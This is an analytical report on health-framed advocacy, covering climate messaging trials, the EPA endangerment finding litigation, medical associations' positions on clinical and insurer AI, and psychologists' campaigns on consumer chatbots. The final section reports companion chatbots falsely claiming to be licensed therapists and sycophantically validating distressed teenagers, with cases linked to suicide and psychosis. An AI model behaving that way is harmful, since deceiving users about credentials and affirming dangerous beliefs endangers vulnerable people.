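In the largest recent trial, the Climate Opinion Research Exchange surveyed more than 30,000 people in Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa for Wellcome in September and October 2025. It tested 12 health messages against four traditional climate messages, the Mail & Guardian reported. A campaign group's press release, Carbon News' *Health-framed messages are twice as effective at shifting people's attitudes* (2026), calls health messages "twice as effective" in its headline but describes them as shifting attitudes "twice as often" in its text. A message that often shifts attitudes by a tiny amount would do well on the second measure without being very effective.

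*Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (Chan, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 studies with more than 183,000 participants. In four of five comparisons, people who read a health message supported climate policy more than people who read nothing on the subject. When studies compared health messages with environmental ones, five favoured the health message and four found no difference. Only eight of the 44 randomized trials met at least three of the five quality criteria. The others often fell short because researchers did not report details such as how they had assigned people to groups.

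The evidence on party differences is also mixed. Six studies found that health messages worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, while two found that stressing health benefits raised support among Republicans only. Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers do not yet know whether health framing reduces polarization. Uppalapati and colleagues are more optimistic, but their team includes Kotcher and Maibach, who ran several of the experiments they review. I find the more cautious conclusion easier to defend because several of the encouraging results were measured minutes after people finished reading the messages.

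### From attitudes to action

Health messages have a much weaker record when researchers measure what people do. In four of the randomized trials that Chan and colleagues reviewed, readers could take a real political step, such as clicking a link to sign a petition. The health message made no difference in two of these trials. In the other two, people who had read it were less likely to act than people who had read an ordinary climate message.

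Levine and Kline found that stressing personal health risks increased concern but reduced willingness to sign a petition. They suggest that reminding people they could fall ill may make them feel less able to spend time and effort on politics. If that's right, campaigners would do better to talk about the health of the whole community and what a policy would improve. Dasandi and colleagues also found that messages about effects on the world worked better than messages about effects on the reader.

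In one experiment, researchers tested health and environmental messages on 335 members of the Canadian Parliament and tracked what they posted on Twitter afterwards. The health message was no better at getting them to post in favour of climate action. Posting on Twitter takes little political commitment, and none of the trials in the review measured whether a law changed.

Health messages did change behaviour when the behaviour protected the reader. People who read about the health effects of air pollution were more likely to check air quality or take precautions, particularly if the message included advice that was easy to follow. These steps are useful to someone with asthma, but they don't reduce emissions, and some, such as running an air purifier, use electricity.

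These trials mostly tested written messages without a doctor delivering them, so they show little about how much the public's trust in clinicians would add to a message's effect. They also can't show whether presenting AI risk as a health issue would work.

### The endangerment finding

In American law, a finding about health can oblige the government to act whether or not it persuades the public. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set emission standards for new vehicles if it judges that a pollutant from them contributes to air pollution that may endanger "public health or welfare". In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. The EPA then had to decide whether those gases endangered public health or welfare, or give a good scientific reason for not deciding.

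In December 2009 the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger both health and welfare. The agency relied on the indirect effects of a changing climate, such as more heatwaves, worse smog and more extreme weather, because breathing carbon dioxide at outdoor levels does not make people ill. It did not have to decide whether the benefits of regulation justified the cost before making the finding, but the finding then required it to regulate emissions from cars. It set the first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010.

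The health frame deserves only some of the credit for the EPA's finding. Health evidence gave the finding a second basis, but the Act also defines "welfare" to include effects on crops, weather and climate, so the agency could have reached the same legal result without mentioning health. The EPA drew mainly on assessments by climate scientists, and Congress had written the crucial words decades before the Lancet commissions.

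The EPA repealed the finding on 12 February 2026, along with its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency claims the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Health, environmental groups sue EPA over Trump administration change to climate rules* (2026). When it proposed the change in 2025, it argued that the Act covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not gases that act through the global climate. It also argued that regulating American vehicles would be futile because it would barely affect global warming.

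The futility argument would excuse every country from regulating any source of emissions, although it is true that no single country's cars determine the world's temperature. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2007, when it held that an agency may tackle a large problem one step at a time. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), an analysis by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), examines how far the EPA's reasoning conflicts with that ruling.

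Within a week, on 18 February, 17 public health and environmental groups filed the first lawsuit, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, is named after a professional body for people who work in public health. The American Lung Association, a health charity, is also suing, as Scientific American's *EPA faces lawsuit over scrapping the ‘endangerment finding’* reported. In March, 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties filed their own challenge.

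*Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, describes an April petition in which 16 health and environmental organizations also asked the EPA itself to reconsider and disputed the futility argument. The petitioners objected that the EPA had relied on technical analysis it produced after the public comment period closed, according to Harvard EELP's timeline. According to a later court filing by the states and environmental groups, quoted at length in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), the EPA first relied on a draft report by a small group of climate sceptics, then replaced it in the final rule with a new analysis that nobody outside the agency had been able to check.

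The repeal of the endangerment finding took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Two days later, the federal appeals court in Washington DC put off setting dates for the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions (Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). In June, environmental and public health groups brought another challenge, this time over the EPA's procedure (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). In July, many of the states, cities and environmental groups asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so the EPA could redo its analysis.

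By mid-August the court had still not scheduled the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president takes office in 2029. The challengers say they want the EPA to follow the rules. Delay hurts them because the repeal remains in force while they wait. In September the environmental law group Earthjustice reported in *Trump's EPA Rolled Back the 'Endangerment Finding.' We're Taking Them to Court* (2026) that the EPA was extending its rollback to power plants.

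Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) say the case will almost certainly reach the Supreme Court, whose membership has changed greatly since 2007. The judges will decide whether the EPA read the Clean Air Act correctly and followed the proper procedure. Health organizations can explain what warming does to patients, but their evidence may have little effect if the Court decides that Congress never gave the agency the power to regulate greenhouse gases.

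### Attention, emissions and cleaner air

Critics of the health campaign can point out that worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 32 billion tonnes in 2009, when the first Lancet commission reported, to about 38 billion in 2025. Over the same period, doctors published commission reports, annual reports and editorials, and gained a day for health at the UN climate conference.

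They also won some public attention, at least in the United States. Uppalapati and colleagues report that the share of Americans who expected wildfire smoke to become a greater health risk in their community over the next decade rose from 26% in 2014 to 54% in 2020. But people who doubted or dismissed climate change learned little or nothing about its health effects in those years. In a 2024 survey summarized by the Climate Advocacy Lab, only 16% of Americans thought global warming was doing a moderate amount or a great deal of harm to their own health.

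Nobody knows what emissions would have been without the campaign, so their overall rise does not prove that it failed. For the same reason, campaigners cannot claim credit where emissions fell. Economic growth in Asia affected the total far more than anything doctors published, and cheap gas, wind and solar power explain much of the decline of coal in rich countries.

The best reply to the critics comes from measures that clean the local air. American conservatives are more likely to support clean energy policies when told that these will reduce air pollution than when told about climate change, according to research by Hart and Feldman that Uppalapati and colleagues review. People can see smog and may know a child with asthma, and they benefit from cleaner air even if other countries do nothing.

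From 2000 onwards, for example, the Ontario Medical Association published estimates of the deaths and costs caused by smog, while the province was debating its coal plants. Ontario closed the last of them in 2014, which improved the air and removed a major source of carbon dioxide. Environmental groups also campaigned for the closure, and the province had nuclear and gas plants to replace the coal, so the doctors cannot take sole credit. But they had a specific measure to support and could tell voters how it would benefit their lungs.

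A single death had a similar influence in London. Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with severe asthma who lived near a busy road, died in 2013. In 2020 a coroner ruled that air pollution had contributed to her death, relying partly on evidence from the asthma specialist Stephen Holgate. London extended its charge on the most polluting vehicles to the whole city in 2023. The health argument did not make the charge popular everywhere. A month before the extension, the Conservatives narrowly held a parliamentary seat in outer London after campaigning against it.

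Cleaner air and lower carbon emissions don't always go together. Drivers can avoid London's charge on older vehicles by buying a newer petrol car that emits nearly as much carbon dioxide. Filters can remove most of the particles from a coal plant's exhaust without reducing its carbon dioxide emissions. Doctors who use air quality to argue for climate policy therefore have to choose measures that make people burn less fuel, such as closing coal plants.

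## Medical associations and the rules for AI in patient care

Medical associations have a stronger position on AI in patient care than doctors who campaign on climate change have on energy policy, where they are outsiders. Legislators already expect the associations to advise on who may treat patients, and in several American states the associations' demands have become law. The associations also have more to lose than over climate, because AI can now do part of their members' work.

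### Laws in California and Texas

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before an expensive treatment, and many now use software to assess the requests. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a policy report from November 2024, sets out the association's evidence of harm. It cites a ProPublica investigation into Cigna, which denied 300,000 claims in two months after reviewing each for an average of 1.2 seconds. It also cites patients who sued UnitedHealthcare and Humana, claiming that 90% of one model's denials were faulty. The 90% figure is less reliable because it comes from denials that patients appealed, and very few patients appeal.

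In 2024 the California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, a bill on insurers' use of AI. In California a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill and lobbies for it, while a legislator carries it as its author. State Senator Josh Becker carried SB 1120, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September. Insurers may still use AI to process requests, but only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse or cut care as medically unnecessary. The software must also take account of the patient's own medical history.

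The bill was modest because California already required a licensed professional to make these denials. It mainly confirmed that buying software did not change the rule. The next day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have given developers of the most powerful AI models new duties to prevent catastrophic harms that had not yet happened.

In 2025, Texas went further than California. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the Texas Medical Association backed SB 815, written by a state senator who is a doctor. The law bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" and lets the state's insurance department audit their systems. Because of the word "partly", a reviewer who refused care mainly on an AI's recommendation might break the Texas law while complying with California's.

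Neither law applies to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, as most large American employers do, because federal law exempts their plans from state insurance rules. Doctors can also sign denials with very little review. Cigna's doctors signed off on those 300,000 denials over two months, which at 1.2 seconds each would have taken about 100 hours in total.

The AMA's newer demands deal with this better. In June 2026, its delegates voted to seek yearly audits of insurers' AI tools, with extra audits after any major change to a model, according to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Insurers would also have to disclose the clinical logic behind each refusal, which would give patients something specific to challenge.

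A second California law, AB 489, bars companies from using titles or phrases that imply an AI's advice comes from a licensed clinician, whether in advertisements or in the AI's replies. The California Medical Association sponsored it with the state branch of the Service Employees International Union, which represents many hospital workers, and Newsom signed it in October 2025. The boards that license doctors and nurses can enforce the ban.

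Patients benefit from knowing whether they are talking to a doctor, and doctors also gain from having exclusive use of their titles. But the law does little about the quality of advice. A chatbot can give dangerous advice without breaking this law as long as it states clearly that it is software. This gap also matters for the therapy chatbots that psychologists have campaigned about.

### Whether AI can hold a medical licence

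State laws reserve most diagnosis and prescribing for licensed professionals, so a company that wants AI to do either on its own needs an exception. Utah has granted one to Doctronic, which may use AI to renew some prescriptions without a doctor as part of a pilot with the state's AI office.

Others want a general route to licensing clinical AI. The *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a template for state legislators from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, would license clinical AI according to how independently it acts and how serious the patient's condition is. Its "Anti-Protectionism" finding states that regulation must not protect the economic interests of the people who now do the work. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) proposed a "board of autonomous medical practice" to oversee such licences.

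Supporters' best argument is the shortage of doctors. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Hodges (2026) relays the argument from the AMA's journal *JAMA* that the supply of doctors is tightening as demand rises, which creates a need for AI that can make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each one. For someone who can't get an appointment, the alternative to an AI may be no care.

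Members of the AMA objected in the spring. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, asked the association to write model laws that would declare that AI may not replace a physician in prescribing or managing care, and would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from opening the way to independent licences. The resolution's preamble mentions the Utah pilot, Cicero's bill and several ways AI could help patients, including those in rural areas, but no patient whom AI has harmed. The stated reasons are mostly about competitors, though Tyroch may still be right about the danger.

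The agenda for the AMA's June meeting (AMA, 2026) listed a resolution called "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence". *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the delegates committed the AMA to pressing for laws on autonomous tools. These laws would require the tools to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and to have safety and effectiveness data that outsiders can audit. The AMA would also study licensing. By November it had reached a position on licensing, which it announced under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

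The requirement for safety data protects patients directly. The requirement for a doctor's direction is harder to judge, because it would apply even to a tool that had been shown to be safe. The AMA seemed more flexible in an October framework for AI agents. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* that the framework includes four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensing. If AI can earn authority through evidence, the AMA needs to explain how much evidence would let it act without a doctor, or why no amount would.

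### Who pays when AI is wrong

Doctors worry a lot about being sued over an AI's mistake. The AMA's policy, which Tyroch's resolution reprints, is that liability should fall on whoever best knows a system's risks and can best prevent the harm. Under this policy, the developer of an AI that diagnoses patients independently would have to accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. A hospital that forced doctors to use a tool would be liable for harm the doctors could not prevent. If a contract stopped users from revealing a tool's flaws, the party enforcing it would be liable.

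The policy assigns blame sensibly. A developer can test a model on thousands of cases, while a doctor sees one answer at a time and usually can't tell how the model reached it. The policy protects doctors only when they had no reason to know that something was wrong with the tool.

But the AMA has been less supportive of duties for doctors. Its 2024 report describes a federal rule that requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but "strongly opposed" the new liability for physicians that came with it. In 2025, the AMA again asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors when it advised the White House on its AI plan. A patient might reasonably ask why doctors should have the final say over AI if they want to limit their liability for mistakes.

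*Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) quotes Richard Anderson, head of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, on the legal risk of following AI advice. Courts compare a doctor's decision with the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI and harms the patient has departed from that standard. If the advice works, nobody sues, and the doctor gets no legal credit.

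Doctors therefore have a reason to ignore AI whenever it disagrees with usual practice, even when it is right. A legal change that removed that penalty but still held doctors responsible for careless use could benefit patients as well as doctors. The AMA press release *AMA advances framework for clinical AI liability* calls for "clear accountability", which would help only if courts and legislators agreed on who is accountable.

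### The FDA and generative AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 882 AI devices by May 2024, most of them for radiology, according to a 2024 report by the American Medical Association (AMA). General-purpose chatbots fell outside the FDA's definition of a medical device, even though doctors and patients were already asking them medical questions. In its policy, the AMA calls for national rules and says that voluntary compliance "is not sufficient".

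In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices built with generative AI. Owens reports that the agency was considering assessing them much as physicians are assessed. In *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, the AMA asks for "risk-based oversight", meaning closer scrutiny of tools that could do more harm.

Of all the AMA's positions, its support for independent testing of AI gives the least reason to suspect self-interest. Testing protects patients, and AI makers would pay most of the cost. It could even work against the association, because an AI that passed an exam modeled on a doctor's would have a stronger case for working without a doctor.

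### The August framework and other medical bodies

The AMA set out its general view in August 2026 in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a five-page document written with the Digital Medicine Society. It gives doctors five lasting responsibilities: maintaining trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology, and training the next generation. Its stated aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today".

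That is a real concession, but the framework cites no trials and gives no test for deciding when a task should pass to a machine. It says physicians should help define which responsibilities stay "physician-led", so the profession would have a large say in which of its tasks it gave up. Its subtitle, *An Enduring Scope of Practice*, also suggests that it was written with the legal boundaries of the job in mind.

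The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, has its own policy, the *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*. The title includes both the usual term and "augmented intelligence," which the AMA prefers. National associations can cite the statement when they lobby their governments, but it has no legal force.

The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics paper on 31 August. The College's *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) summarizes its position that AI can improve the efficiency and quality of care, but that doctors must use it with "clinical integrity and professionalism". In an earlier paper, quoted by Medical Economics, the College held that AI should "complement and not supplant" the decisions of "physicians and other clinicians".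 The AMA's policy leaves out those other clinicians.

### Kennedy's second opinion

On 29 September 2026, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appeared with Vice President JD Vance at a health summit in Washington and said that AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which a doctor can't read in a six-minute visit.

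Kennedy added that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. Another OpenAI executive made a similar claim from the stage. OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor the event, according to an *Epoch Times* report that Littrell cites. Both companies would gain if every doctor felt legally obliged to use their products.

Six physician organizations replied the next day, although the College's copy of their statement is dated 1 October. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". They did not name Kennedy or anyone else. They agreed that AI had "tremendous potential" and argued that doctors evaluate patients in context and take responsibility for the care they give.

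The organizations were right to object to the malpractice claim. In an AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% said they used AI professionally, but that can mean drafting notes or summarizing research, so the survey doesn't show that competent doctors now check every diagnosis with AI. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, but "piecemeal."

The reply was weaker on Kennedy's main point. Whether AI diminishes doctors' expertise concerns the profession's standing, but a patient wants to know whether AI would catch something the doctor missed. The organizations could have answered that question with evidence, or said that overworked doctors need longer appointments. Kennedy's six-minute visit supports giving doctors AI more than it supports trusting AI over them.

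### What the nursing unions want

Nurses often encounter AI in tools their employer has bought. Hospitals use these tools to estimate how sick patients are, plan how many nurses a ward needs, and warn of dangerous infections. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, wants hospitals and developers to prove that a tool is safe before it is used on patients, and wants nurses to be able to override it without being punished.

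In April 2024, members of National Nurses United demonstrated against AI at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco. The union also surveyed more than 2,300 nurses that year, and 60% disagreed that their employer would put patient safety first when introducing AI. Nurses who answer a union's survey may be unhappier than most, and their distrust of employers doesn't show that AI tools have harmed anyone.

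Nurses' unions have an interest in keeping nurses employed, but patients also have reason to worry if a hospital uses AI to cut staff, because research has linked heavier patient loads per nurse to higher death rates in hospital. When nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at private hospitals in New York City in January 2026, their demands included safeguards on AI.

### Patients' safety and doctors' interests

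The AMA's policy states that medical decisions should generally have a "qualified human in the loop" who can overrule the AI. It defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. California's law on insurers also accepts other licensed professionals who are competent to judge the case.

More than half of American states let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's supervision. The AMA has long opposed this, and has carried the dispute over scope of practice into its AI policy. It is hard to see why a nurse practitioner who may legally diagnose a patient alone could not check an AI's diagnosis of that patient, though the AMA can argue that physicians train for longer and will notice more of an AI's errors.

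The AMA also words its demands differently depending on who would have to do the work. It says insurers' tools "must be transparently audited" at least once a year. At the June meeting, it decided that training is "highly recommended" for doctors who let AI write their clinical notes, though it acknowledges that errors in those notes can also harm patients. It also opposes making doctors bear the cost of AI systems without sufficient payment.

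The safety arguments may still be sincere. Rules on insurers help patients get care and doctors get paid for it, although some of the treatments insurers refuse are unnecessary. The AMA also asks doctors to disclose AI that affects medical decisions, which gives them extra work for the patient's benefit. But the AMA once took tobacco companies' money while opposing warning labels, so legislators have good reason to check its safety claims against evidence.

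Its opponents have interests too. Joe Lonsdale, who founded the Cicero Institute, and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the most prominent recent case for AI without doctors, are both technology investors. Khosla's firm was an early backer of OpenAI.

### Trials of AI against doctors

Khosla and the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel made that case in *JAMA* in August 2026. They argued that generative AI already matches or beats doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They concluded that AI alone "is likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care" for this kind of work. They expected autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

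A study reported in April 2026 gives them some support. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors the same written records of fewer than 80 emergency patients. With only the information available at triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about two thirds of cases, while the doctors did so in roughly half. Other doctors scored the answers without knowing which were the model's.

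The study tested diagnosis, not the decision about whom to treat first, although news reports called it a triage trial. Nobody treated a patient on the model's advice. The doctors also read records instead of examining patients, which removed one of their advantages. On the other hand, OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and the best models have improved a great deal since then.

The claim that adding a doctor can make AI worse rests partly on a 2024 trial led by researchers at Stanford. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 76%, compared with about 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored around 90%. Many doctors apparently failed to use good advice, which is a problem for a policy that relies on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

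Other evidence supports combining clinicians with AI. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. Clinicians with an AI assistant that warned them of possible errors made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in patient outcomes, and it didn't include a group treated by AI alone, so it can't settle the argument with Emanuel and Khosla.

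A small randomized trial from 2023 measured an outcome that matters to patients, how quickly they reached the right insulin dose. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI took a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those under usual medical care, according to Medical Economics. Adjusting insulin is a repetitive task with fairly clear rules, but many medical tasks are like that, including the prescription renewals in Utah.

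### The associations' best reply

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies Emanuel and Khosla relied on were simulations. He also asked whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. The first objection is stronger, because what people want may change once they have seen AI work.

Written cases leave out much of what makes medicine difficult, because someone has already asked the right questions, examined the patient and decided what belongs in the record. Researchers at Oxford showed how much this matters by giving nearly 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical situations. Language models given the full descriptions identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people using ordinary sources such as web searches.

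Doctors can also point out that a faulty update to a popular AI could harm many more patients than one bad doctor, because it could repeat the same mistake in thousands of clinics before anyone noticed. Human reviewers who think independently of the software might catch the mistake.

They would have to keep their skills to do so. In a 2025 Polish study, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths fell from about 28% to 22% after the doctors had become used to working with AI. Emanuel and Khosla see the risk of such deskilling as a reason to rely less on doctors, while the AMA sees it as a reason to protect their training, which it asked for in its August framework.

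These arguments justify testing AI on real patients, one task at a time, before letting it work alone, but not permanently reserving every task for doctors. If a careful trial found that AI renewed prescriptions more safely without a doctor's approval, a rule requiring that approval would protect doctors and put patients at greater risk.

### Risks outside health care

The August framework deals only with medical care and the medical profession. It doesn't mention biological weapons, loss of control over AI, or the safety practices of the companies that build the most powerful models. The June 2026 AMA resolutions that Henry describes cover clinical tools, medical records and insurers. An AMA state policy brief covers insurers' use of AI, transparency and physicians' liability.

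The 2024 report comes closest to addressing a wider danger when it discusses cyberattacks. It describes the February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a medical payments processor, which disrupted thousands of practices, hospitals and pharmacies. It also warns that attackers could manipulate a medical AI into making wrong diagnoses or copy a valuable model. These examples concern harm to patients, their privacy and the organizations that own the models. They could support stronger security for AI in general, but the AMA discusses them as problems for health care.

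The American College of Physicians went slightly beyond patient care in its 2024 position paper, which asked for continued efforts to measure AI's environmental effects and for consideration of how to reduce them, according to Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024). Those effects reach people who never see a doctor, but they are far from the catastrophic risks that worry some AI researchers.

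This narrow focus is legitimate, since associations that represent doctors know a lot about prescriptions and insurance, and their members would probably disagree about human extinction. But a legislator shouldn't take the AMA's support for a clinical AI law as support for limits on frontier AI, or its silence on catastrophic risk as a judgement that the risk is small.

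## Psychologists, paediatricians and consumer chatbots

Nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, which investigates for Congress. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are not medical products and no clinician supervises the conversations, so rules for hospitals and insurers do not apply to them.

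Psychologists took up the problem early. The American Psychological Association (APA) represents more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates. (Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, have a separate association.) The APA has done more than any other health organization to present consumer chatbots as a health issue, though it seldom supplied the facts that made politicians act.

### The letter to the FTC

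In December 2024 the American Psychological Association (APA) wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, asking it to investigate chatbots that claimed to be mental health professionals. A lawsuit filed that month against Character.AI by the parents of two teenagers helped prompt the letter, according to Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025). Character.AI lets people invent fictional characters and chat with them, and some users had made characters called "therapist" or "psychologist".

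Arthur Evans, the APA's chief executive, presented the association's case to an FTC panel in February 2025. He cited the experiences of two boys, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had died by suicide after months of using companion chatbots, one of which falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. A 17-year-old with autism in Texas had become violent towards his parents while confiding in a chatbot that played a psychologist. When he asked it about the conflict at home, it told him that his "entire childhood" had been "robbed" from him.

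The families and their lawyers supplied the facts, and Evans added a clinical judgement. He argued that the bots encouraged dangerous beliefs that a trained therapist would challenge, and that a therapist who gave the same answers could lose their licence. Many people would read those replies as kind, so it helps to have a psychologist explain why constant agreement can hurt someone in distress.

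But the APA concentrated on chatbots' false claims to be therapists, the part of the problem closest to its members' interests. News coverage of Sewell's death centred on his attachment to a bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and no rule about professional titles would have affected that attachment. His mother, Megan Garcia, wanted more than honest labelling and said chatbots should go through clinical trials and FDA oversight before anyone used them for mental health.

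In June 2025 consumer, disability and digital rights groups took the licensing argument further. They sent their complaint, Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states. They only copied the APA on it.

### From the lawsuits to a federal inquiry

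The pressure grew in August 2025, when Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. Later that month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

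On 11 September the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI (Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025)). It asked how they tested their chatbots' safety, limited harm to children and warned parents. The Hill reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the inquiry a study and said in the same statement that the United States must keep its lead in the industry.

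The APA had asked for an investigation nine months earlier, so it can fairly claim to have warned first. But the FTC acted within weeks of the Reuters story and the Raine lawsuit, and it asked mainly about children and companionship rather than fake credentials. The timing suggests that journalists and bereaved parents did more than the APA to start the inquiry, although the FTC has not explained why it acted.

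Five days later, Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, told a Senate subcommittee about their sons. Mitch Prinstein testified for the APA at the same hearing. In his written evidence, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025), he asked senators to treat AI as "a public health and human development issue" as well as a technical and economic one. He argued that well-being and safety would then count as measures of success, alongside innovation.

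Prinstein relied mostly on older research into how children develop. Teenagers learn to handle disagreement by disagreeing with people, so a companion that always approves of them may deprive them of practice. He told the senators that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act", and acknowledged in a footnote that some of his sources were preprints or preliminary data. Acting on that evidence is reasonable when the measure imposes little burden, such as making a chatbot disclose that it is a machine, but the evidence is a weaker basis for keeping all teenagers off a product that might help some of them.

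Prinstein also passed on concerns from experts convened by Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital to discuss AI toys for toddlers. They worried that talking toys could disrupt children's attachment to their parents, teach badly, expose them to biased or unsuitable material, and fail to teach them that AI can be wrong. Prinstein described the consequences of disrupted attachment as "unknown, but likely damaging", but research on toys does not yet show that damage is likely.

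His testimony also overstated the lack of regulation. He wanted the public to learn that "no regulations exist to ensure the safety of these products", but Utah, Nevada and Illinois already had laws in force on mental health chatbots. Those laws did little about general-purpose chatbots.

Politicians continued to draw heavily on the press. In October, California's two US senators wrote to the FTC, citing the New York Times, the Washington Post and NPR in their footnotes (Schiff and Padilla, *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson*, 2025). In December, 42 state and territorial attorneys general demanded better safeguards from 13 AI companies and set a January deadline for commitments, according to HMP Global Events' *US state attorneys-general demand better AI safeguards* (2026). Their objection to "sycophantic" and delusional replies was much the same argument that Evans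 had made to the FTC. Their letter followed several deaths and hospital admissions for psychosis, according to PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix ‘Delusion’ Outputs by Chatbots* (2025).

Some companies changed their products before any court or regulator ordered them to. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

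### What the professional bodies advised

The American Psychological Association (APA) issued a health advisory on AI and adolescents in June 2025 and a broader one, *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, in November. The November advisory separates general-purpose chatbots from wellness apps that use generative AI and from apps that use no AI. The distinction matters because some purpose-built apps appear to reduce stress, loneliness or symptoms of depression, while studies of general-purpose chatbots "do not allow for strong conclusions".

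The APA advised people not to rely on either kind of chatbot for psychotherapy, but accepted that chatbots might support treatment by a human professional. It asked developers to remind users that they are talking to a machine, suggest breaks, interrupt dangerous conversations and limit features that make a chatbot seem human. It asked policymakers for measures including evidence-based standards for every kind of mental health tool, better federal oversight and a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, but did not call for a ban on AI therapy.

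Its demand for federal oversight addresses a gap in regulation. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI has pointed out that companies can avoid having a chatbot regulated as a medical device by selling it as a "wellness" product or adding a disclaimer. The FDA had not authorized any mental health chatbot by November 2026.

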